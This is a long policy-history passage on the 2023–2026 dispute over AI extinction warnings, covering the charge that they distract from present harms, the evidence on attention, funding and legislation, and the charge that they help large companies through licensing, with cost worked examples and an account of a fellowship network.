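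After ChatGPT, speaking remains the better choice even if advisers achieve fairly little. They need only reduce the harm from flawed rules from 30 to about 26. If they make no difference, silence is again better, though by a small margin. Silence is also better if their warnings impress the government more with AI's power than with its danger, and so raise the harm from racing from 40 to more than about 56. This part of the original worry about attention hazards still applies after ChatGPT, since a minister who has heard of AI may not have thought of racing to build it. Wasil's critic from 2018 thought it was too late to prevent that as well. He guessed that there was a more than 95 percent chance that people close to the American and Chinese militaries were already pursuing AI.

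The example leaves out the good that an attentive government might do, which would favour speaking, and the credibility that advocates would lose by speaking too early.

### The case for continued caution

In June 2023, a cautionary note about credibility circulated among safety advocates. Its author feared that their efforts had been too successful too soon. The public was hearing that the danger was urgent, but the author thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. If by 2028 AI had brought many benefits and some of the harms predicted by critics of present-day systems, but nothing close to a catastrophe, people would remember 2023 as the year when everyone agreed that AI would kill them, and laugh. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would be embarrassed. Advocates would have lost their audience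 just as the real danger began, and winning it back would be harder than winning it the first time.

This argument differs from the earlier case for discretion in that its author did not ask anyone to go quiet. The author accepted that so much early awareness might prove necessary, and wanted advocates to admit openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, while explaining why some choices could not wait. The author also urged them not to antagonise researchers working on present harms, partly because those researchers were likely to look right in five years, and partly because the two groups already shared proposals such as outside evaluation, licensing and liability. Finally, the author warned that the famous signatures might conceal a majority of AI researchers who still did not think the risk serious and imminent.

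One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033, and nobody would think the advocates of 2023 had raised a false alarm. The author accepted this as a strong counterargument. Progress since then has been fast enough to make the long lull look unlikely. Another reader worried that people who enjoyed the benefits of impressive AI and saw none of the predicted disasters might conclude that the advocates had held back something wonderful, and become less willing to believe in the risk.

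In Washington, Wasil found that established advocates worried that inexperienced or socially awkward newcomers would damage existing work. He thought the fear was reasonable but found the culture too dismissive of new efforts. He would have preferred the established advocates to describe specific mistakes and explain how to avoid them. Congress had not yet made up its mind about AI, but he guessed that this opportunity might not last because the subject could become partisan. If advocates waited until they were better prepared, they would have a stronger case, but lawmakers might already have formed their views with help from others.

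## The charge of distraction from present harms, and its tests

The cautious advocates of June 2023 worried mainly about their own credibility. Researchers who studied bias, surveillance and working conditions thought the warnings drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting, and several had said so within days of the pause letter. If they were right, the case for speaking omitted the harm from this distraction. In the invented figures for the period after ChatGPT, speaking was better than silence by 15.5, so silence would become the better policy again if that harm were larger than 15.5.

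### The charge and the people who made it

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems and calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell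 called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Part of the complaint was about blame, since a story in which a machine escapes its makers includes no employer or police force for a regulator to pursue.

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set a present harm beside each of the letter's fears. On the fear of floods of propaganda, they countered that people were already trusting false output. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. On the fear that all jobs would end, they pointed to companies that were already using artists' work without payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. On the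 fear of losing control over civilisation, they pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential details. They accepted that someone should think about the long term, but said that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made the most specific version of the charge in her book *Unmasking AI*. In a passage reposted by AIPressRoom as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Another passage, in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police falsely arrested because of AI. She did not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and suggested that governments begin by banning autonomous weapons.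 Her test of whether companies sincerely feared extinction, as they claimed, was whether they would stop releasing the tools they said might cause it.

Few of these writers explained how the distraction would work. The best attempt was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic danger can come to dominate a debate. Rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence may also fit present problems badly. For example, limiting the open release of models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

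Richards and colleagues claimed that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, but not the reverse. Finite attention alone cannot establish this, because time spent on deepfakes also takes time away from runaway machines. Their claim depends instead on the view that extinction would require several visible steps first, such as automated weapons or a fully automated economy, and that work on present problems would let people intervene at each one.

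People inside the AI industry also made the charge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, was a vice president at Google. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. On the first day of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation crowd out "proximate challenges" such as election interference. LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023) reports that he also preferred regulating uses of AI to regulating the technology itself. IBM had argued the same in the Senate. Rules on uses tend to fall on whoever deploys a model, which suits a company that mainly builds models. A company could therefore gain from the distraction charge as well as from the warnings the charge was aimed at.

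### What would count as evidence

The word "distraction" covers three claims, each needing different evidence. If extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms, then people who have just read about extinction should express less concern about bias or job losses than people who have not. If it takes money and staff from work on present harms, then organisations doing that work should find it harder to raise funds and hire than they otherwise would. If it takes legislative time, then legislators should shift hearings, bills and drafting hours from present harms to catastrophic ones.

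The charge is hard to test mainly because of the words "than they otherwise would". Suppose a committee held four hearings on AI in 2022, all about present harms, and 20 in 2023, of which 12 were about present harms and eight about extinction. Hearings on present harms tripled, but this record doesn't show whether the warnings about extinction increased or reduced them. If the committee would have held 18 hearings on present harms had nobody mentioned extinction, the warnings reduced the number by six. If it would have held only ten, because extinction was what made the senators curious about AI, the warnings added two.

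The release of ChatGPT makes the problem worse, since it probably increased interest in everything to do with AI at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point against the related claim that talk of extinction produced the hype and investment of 2023. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

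### The public can worry about both

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 participants in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening lines about one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

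Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the June study, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

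One result supports the charge. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck even if no effect were real. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger June study found a rise of 0.11, and its reported *p*-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as May's therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

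These experiments are good evidence against the claim about public concern, at least over a few minutes, but they cannot show what a year of such headlines does. Respondents could also rate everything as serious, whereas the Noema argument is about having to choose. The first two studies included a ranking question, which is closer to a forced choice, but the article gives effect sizes only for the ratings. And respondents to an online survey do not set a committee's agenda. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), interprets the result in the same limited way, as leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

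The press also kept covering present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harmful effects by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall. Left-leaning American outlets concentrated on those risks, and right-leaning ones on malicious use. The sample omits most paywalled articles, which may include much of what officials read. Present harms might also have received an even larger share of coverage without the safety advocates' warnings.

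### Money

In December 2023, an AI governance researcher who was closer to the safety camp than to its critics tested the distraction charge against five kinds of evidence: policy, internet searches, social media followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. The researcher listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms. The grants cover different periods, so they are easier to compare per year.

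| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the spring's warnings. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period. The list shows no successor to a two-year, million-dollar grant that MacArthur made to DAIR in 2021. Funding did not collapse immediately, but foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so figures from 2023 could not show a slower decline.

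They also don't show the share of the total. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which argues for more research on how people use and are affected by AI, says that past grant programmes mainly funded technical safety work with a focus on alignment. Its examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI probably would not have given its money to its critics instead. The British institute spends public money, which a government could more easily have directed to research on discrimination or surveillance, so the charge of distraction is stronger there. None of this evidence counts staff, so it would miss a young researcher who chooses alignment over algorithmic bias.

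### Attention and legislative time

The December 2023 analysis also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with falls of 0.3 in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches about AI ethics, and with rises of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Emily Bender. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The author called this weak evidence, because other things surely influenced both sets of searches and copyright covers far more than AI. Searches for Bender may also have risen because journalists wanted someone to answer the people warning of extinction. That kind of coverage can make a critic better known without drawing more attention to wrongful arrests.

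Government action in 2023 gave the critics limited support. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and election interference. At the British summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. That division of work is sensible if those processes are making progress, unless the summit is the only meeting that heads of government attend.

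Hearings are a closer measure of legislative time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary Committee's website lists for 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Two were wholly about present harms, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. The other four had general titles, such as principles for regulation, under which senators could raise anything. In the first of those four, the exchange between Blumenthal and Altman turned a question about the end of humanity into one about jobs, so the present harm, if anything, displaced the extinction risk.

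American states have mostly ignored extinction risk. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* reports a University of Florida analysis of state bills in 2025, in which the largest topic was government's own use of AI, at 20 percent. Beyond that, states tended to regulate where harms are easy to see. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a further turn towards narrow bills on particular harms. It reports that at least 240 AI bills had been introduced by 1 February.

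Legislators elsewhere have also kept talking about present harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments, where lost jobs and income made up 53.1 percent of the threats members described. Protection for copyright, creative work and the media was the most common subject of their calls for regulation, at 36.1 percent. Copyright also seemed to lose more than any other topic in the search data. But because the study covers speeches about work, it does not show how much time the same parliaments spent discussing extinction.

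IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that attacks AI carries out by itself have since become a main reason for congressional interest in AI. This is awkward for both camps, because legislators are spending more time on frontier models, as critics feared, but the danger that drew their attention has already arrived. Autonomous cyberattacks belong both with the security problems that Narayanan and Kapoor listed among the real harms obscured by science fiction and with the escaping models that Altman named among his reasons for licensing.

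Taken together, the evidence strongly suggests that there has been no collapse in concern, money or legislation for present harms, but it is only weak evidence against a smaller loss, especially where agendas are short, as at summits.

### How much attention an unlikely disaster deserves

If there was some loss, whether it was worth it depends on how likely extinction is. On this point, the best reply to the critics is Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which responds to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. The editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called the subject a magician's sleight of hand. Price, a philosopher, applied a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has perhaps one serious accident in ten million flights, and he took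 that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species. *Nature* would have needed to be extraordinarily sure to dismiss the danger, and it had no body of expertise that could justify such confidence.

Richards and colleagues had anticipated something like this and compared it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes any probability of hell decisive. Such an argument would justify bombing data centres, which hardly any AI researcher wants. Price replied to a similar objection that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was 5 percent, which is high enough that the case for concern doesn't depend on infinite stakes. But Price's rule only helps a government decide when to take a risk seriously, not how many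 of its 20 hearings to spend on it.

The critics' best argument holds even if AI could cause extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, assumed that most signatories of the May statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, governments should start with the harms they can reduce now, and build institutions that could also handle new dangers. They asked why anyone would trust a government to control future AI if it had not done the hard work of controlling present AI. Progress since 2023 has weakened the assumption about timing, but the case for practising on present harms still stands, because an agency that has never forced a company to fix a biased hiring tool will not find it easy to stop one from releasing its most valuable model.

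Some people on the safety side accepted much of this. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that tackling present problems could help to prevent extinction. The December 2023 analysis called the dispute about distraction itself a distraction, since people who agreed on the size of the risks would soon agree on how to divide their attention. But two officials who both put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could still disagree about whether a hearing on it would reduce the risk, or about who would be harmed by the delay to a privacy law.

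### What both camps ask for

The competition for legislative time would matter less if the two camps wanted the same laws, and to some extent they do. In 2023, researchers including Gebru and staff of Google DeepMind signed a statement on AI harms. The former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared it alongside the view of a working group she belonged to. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that the group thought present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. The two camps have largely converged on outside audits, incident reporting and liability, but they want them for different purposes.

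| Measure | Aimed at present harms | Aimed at extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Check a hiring or policing system for bias | Test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities |
| Incident reporting | False arrests, leaked personal data | Loss of control, help with a weapon |
| Liability | People whom a system harms can sue | Developers have a reason to be careful before a disaster, since nobody could sue after an extinction |
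| Open release of models | Often welcome, for scrutiny and competition | Often feared, because nobody can recall a copied model |
| A pause in training | Does nothing about models already in use | Gives time to make new models safe |

Of the five parts of a risk definition, the camps often agree on the tester and sometimes on the consequence, but disagree on the threat and the threshold. A law can therefore adopt a measure both camps support and still serve only one camp. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two American examples. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Both laws also require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither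 law would require a report if police jailed the wrong man because of a face-matching error.

Congress is also moving towards AI audits that focus on catastrophic risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares bills that would license outside bodies to check AI systems. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would license any organisation that is independent of the industry and has rigorous methods for whatever risks it assesses, which could include bias. Under the federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, licensed bodies would examine large developers every six months to verify that they are mitigating catastrophic risks. An auditor working under the federal bill could find that a model discriminates against older job applicants and have no duty to report it.

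## 2023: the charge that extinction warnings help the largest companies

Some critics complained that extinction warnings were a distraction and asked whom they neglected. Others argued that the warnings helped the largest AI companies, and described three ways this might happen. Telling people that a product could end the world might advertise its power. Licensing, which would require government permission to train or release certain models, might shut out small firms and open models, which anyone can download. And rich donors with ties to the companies might place like-minded staff in government offices.

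Any of these could happen on purpose or by accident. An executive who invents a danger to win customers is lying, while one who sincerely describes a danger is not, even if he wins just as many. Either way, the sales don't show whether the danger is real. A smoke alarm company profits from fear of fire and may exaggerate it, but houses still burn down. If Altman were shown to have lied, an official could ignore his signature on the May statement, but she would still have to consider what Hinton said after he left Google. And even if the danger is real, a particular rule against it may help the big companies more than the public.

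### Danger as advertising

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* called claims about existential risk "glorified press releases". The idea is that a machine able to overpower humanity must also be able to do a customer's accounts. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, alleges that the industry's warnings are a deliberate strategy. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with possible future risks.

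*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes how alarm and hype, though seemingly opposites, could support each other even if everyone were sincere. The prospect of catastrophe justifies faster investment in safer systems, and the promise of enormous benefits gives the builders the authority and money to make them.

The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, tested the advertising theory two years after ChatGPT's release. If fear of extinction helped the technology industry, its richest executives should have been spreading it. The newsletter collected their statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology firm who had explicitly said AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. In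 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against the narrower theory that some companies used the warnings to attract investors. Nvidia can sell chips and Microsoft can sell office software without promising a superhuman machine. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they could build something far more powerful than anything on sale, and their chief executives did give the warnings.

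Altman's statements changed as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. One reader of the newsletter commented that this is how someone would behave if they had used the danger to raise money and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. The newsletter's author largely agreed, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015 and that investors, lawyers and regulators had since made him more careful, which would also explain the change.

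Extinction warnings probably did little for ordinary sales. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached a pace of $1.3 billion a year by October 2023, up 30 percent from the summer, mostly because more people were paying for ChatGPT. Subscribers could judge ChatGPT by using it, but investors and ministers had to judge models that did not exist yet, so a frightening description would have influenced them more.

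### Licences as a barrier

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Baptists were people who sincerely thought AI threatened humanity, and the bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open models. Yandle's theory allows the Baptists to be right about alcohol, so Andreessen needed a separate argument that the people warning about AI were wrong. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does.

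Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, alleged intent more directly. He told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large companies would rather not compete with open models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (quoted in TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). He added that lobbyists had used the fear as a weapon. In Business Insider's summary, his position was that Big Tech was lying about some of the risks to shut down competition. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He also told the Financial Times that the idea of AI killing humanity was "preposterous" (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*).

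These critics had financial interests too. Andreessen's firm held a very large portfolio of AI investments, and Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* reports that he was spending millions to promote views that benefited the firm. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, these critics' arguments would fail along with Altman's.

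Hinton replied that Ng's account did not fit him, since he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His reply rebuts the claim that big companies invented the fear, but it does not show why Altman or Amodei expressed it, or whether lobbyists then used it. Ng could have accepted that Hinton was sincere and still objected to the licences.

### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had made a detailed case for licences in July 2023. Four of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, and another had contributed while an OpenAI contractor. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, including Robert Trager, who had worked on the model of races between states. According to a note in the paper, the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim,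 and their employers might not endorse any.

They wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, make developers register and report what they were doing, and ensure that developers followed the standards. To enforce the standards, a regulator might impose fines or require a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one. A licence for release alone might come too late, since someone could steal a model before its release and developers use new models internally first.

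The paper addressed all five parts of a risk definition, though it left some of them open.

| Part | What the paper suggested |
|---|---|
| Threat | Severe risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons, highly persuasive disinformation, catastrophic cyberattacks or escape from human control |
| Threshold | Capabilities that could be dangerous enough, perhaps approximated by 10²⁶ training operations |
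| Test | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of how reliably people can control the model |
| Tester | The developer, with scrutiny from outside experts |
| Consequence | Anything from unrestricted release to no release and possible deletion |

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a law and that the tests were at an early stage. Some of the authors preferred to define frontier AI by whether a developer was trying to push capabilities forward, since a regulator could apply that definition before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. A compute threshold such as 10²⁶ operations is also easy to check in advance, but it covers less of the danger each year as developers get more from the same computing power. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

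The paper also anticipated the barrier argument. It warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that regulators without enough expertise could be captured by an industry that knew more than they did. Its proposed remedies included independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, waiting periods before officials could join companies they had regulated, and subsidies for small developers. This makes it hard to read the paper as a covert attempt to shut out rivals. But the remedies need money and separate laws, and a company could support licensing without working to get the remedies adopted.

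The paper also described licences as excessive for the models of 2023, none of which seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI would not have needed one for GPT-4. The proposal resembled the one Altman had made to the Senate two months earlier. Some of his OpenAI colleagues had helped write the paper, so an official who consulted it for a second opinion on his testimony would partly have been hearing from OpenAI again.

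The term "frontier AI" also became controversial. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their joint Frontier Model Forum among the organisations that adopted the term. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued for rejecting it because of the harm it does. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because Americans once used talk of a frontier to justify seizing land and exploiting the people who lived there. The word also flatters the companies by implying that they are ahead of everyone else. Its effect on scope probably matters more to a regulator, because a law on frontier AI leaves out narrower systems such as face recognition, however much harm they do.

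### How a fixed cost falls on large and small firms

The barrier argument depends on compliance costs not shrinking with firm size. Suppose every developer must spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, about 0.8 percent for OpenAI at its October 2023 revenue pace, and 50 percent for a company with $20 million in sales.

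A large company can gain from the rule even though it pays too. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to earn back the $10 million, which is only 0.5 percent of its $10 billion in sales. The company therefore benefits if the rule keeps away rivals that would have taken more than $50 million of its sales.

An exemption for small developers changes this. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Illinois has taken the same approach, and New York adopted California's language in March 2026. The table applies the same revenue threshold to the hypothetical $10 million cost.

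| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | Nothing |
| $400 million | 2.5% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the exemption, the heaviest burden falls from half of a firm's revenue to a fiftieth. The large company still pays its $10 million, but the rule no longer protects it from new rivals, so a company that wanted a barrier should dislike the exemption. Some protection returns when a rival grows enough to lose the exemption. A firm just under the line with a 20% profit margin would need about $550 million in sales to earn as much as it did before crossing, so it might delay growing or sell itself to one of the largest companies.

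Anderljung and colleagues proposed a different exemption, for models trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ operations. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. A $10 million compliance cost would add about a tenth to that. At the same price per operation, a model at the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million to train, so the same compliance cost would double the total.

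The two exemptions also treat a well-funded start-up differently. A company with $20 million in revenue and $300 million from investors can train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An exemption based on computing would not help it, while one based on revenue would spare it the strictest rules. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when its developer has few customers, so whoever sets the revenue threshold is choosing how much of that risk to accept for the sake of competition.

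Paperwork may not be the largest cost. Suppose a licence delays a new model by three months, and the company loses a tenth of its sales while it waits. At OpenAI's 2023 rate of sales, the loss would be about $33 million, more than three times the assumed compliance cost. If the regulator refused the licence, the company could lose far more. A strict licence is therefore a risky way for a leading company to protect itself, and a lenient one that it expects to get every time is much more attractive.

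### What remains of the argument for open models

Exemptions for small developers do less to protect open models. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites. Meta's revenue would be far too high for it to qualify for any small-firm exemption. If rules discouraged Meta from releasing a model, an exempt start-up that built its product on that model would still lose access to it.

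Some safety duties are also impossible to carry out after an open release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release, repeat a lighter risk assessment perhaps every three months, and be able to withdraw the model quickly. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do all this, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore amount to a ban on open release, while closed developers could comply with some money and effort.

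The paper also considered minimal requirements for releasing models that used one or two orders of magnitude less computing than the threshold. This was a possible way to address the risk that someone could take an open model from below the threshold and train it until it passed. Two orders below 10²⁶ is 10²⁴, which costs about $1 million at the same price. Requirements at that level would reach some of the small and academic developers whom the exemption was meant to protect.

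Ng was therefore right that open models had more to lose from this kind of regulation than closed ones. Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of the case for open models, agreeing that they make good technology cheaper and let academics study large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. They wanted developers to hold back only models with potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that release was safe, as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until there is a patch. Whether this would be a modest delay or a permanent ban depends on who has to prove safety and how, and a closed rival should not decide that.

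### The fellowship network

The version of the charge about a network of AI policy fellows came mainly from a Politico investigation published in October 2023. According to Lazzaro's account of the investigation, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

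Lazzaro described this influence as covert. However, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had advertised its fellowship publicly. Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists congressional offices, executive agencies and think tanks as possible hosts. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records $2,869,940 for that year's fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity. The payments were legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits cover such salaries. Still, a voter who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had little reason to guess who paid the fellow's salary.

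The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded to place fellows, described its purpose differently. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a young non-profit that wanted to bring technical expertise into government, where officials had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Congressional staff had asked Wasil in meetings that spring what a language model was, which suggests the need was real. But the Chronicle also reports that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. A senator seeking expertise from outside the AI companies could therefore still get a fellow whose funder had close ties to one of them.

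Lazzaro establishes who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not what they changed. Showing influence would require finding clauses that a fellow added, or comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not. Even if the fellows did draw more attention to extinction risk, that would not necessarily have helped OpenAI. Matsakis reported that some of the new think tanks, most of them linked to the same movement, were pushing for limits on the development of advanced models. A firm limit would have hurt the leading companies most.

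The network could still have narrowed the advice Congress received. Matsakis, who thought there were good arguments against making such risks the main focus of AI policy, wanted lawmakers to hear from people outside this "bubble". Her point holds even if every fellow was honest and no company asked for anything. Some people within the movement had a different worry about its funders. In an online discussion of the Politico report, one participant cited Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence inside the companies. If Elmore was right, company ties made the advice milder, which is nearly the opposite of using exaggerated fears to win strict rules.

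The spending figures are also hard to compare. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million, while Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The first figure covers several years and much besides lobbying, and the second covers a single year of lobbying on every subject from tax to privacy, so neither shows how much anyone spent to influence an AI bill. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the charge against Horizon, after the argument had moved on to chip exports. It reports that the effective altruism movement, alongside national security hawks, tended to favour controls on those exports.

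### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

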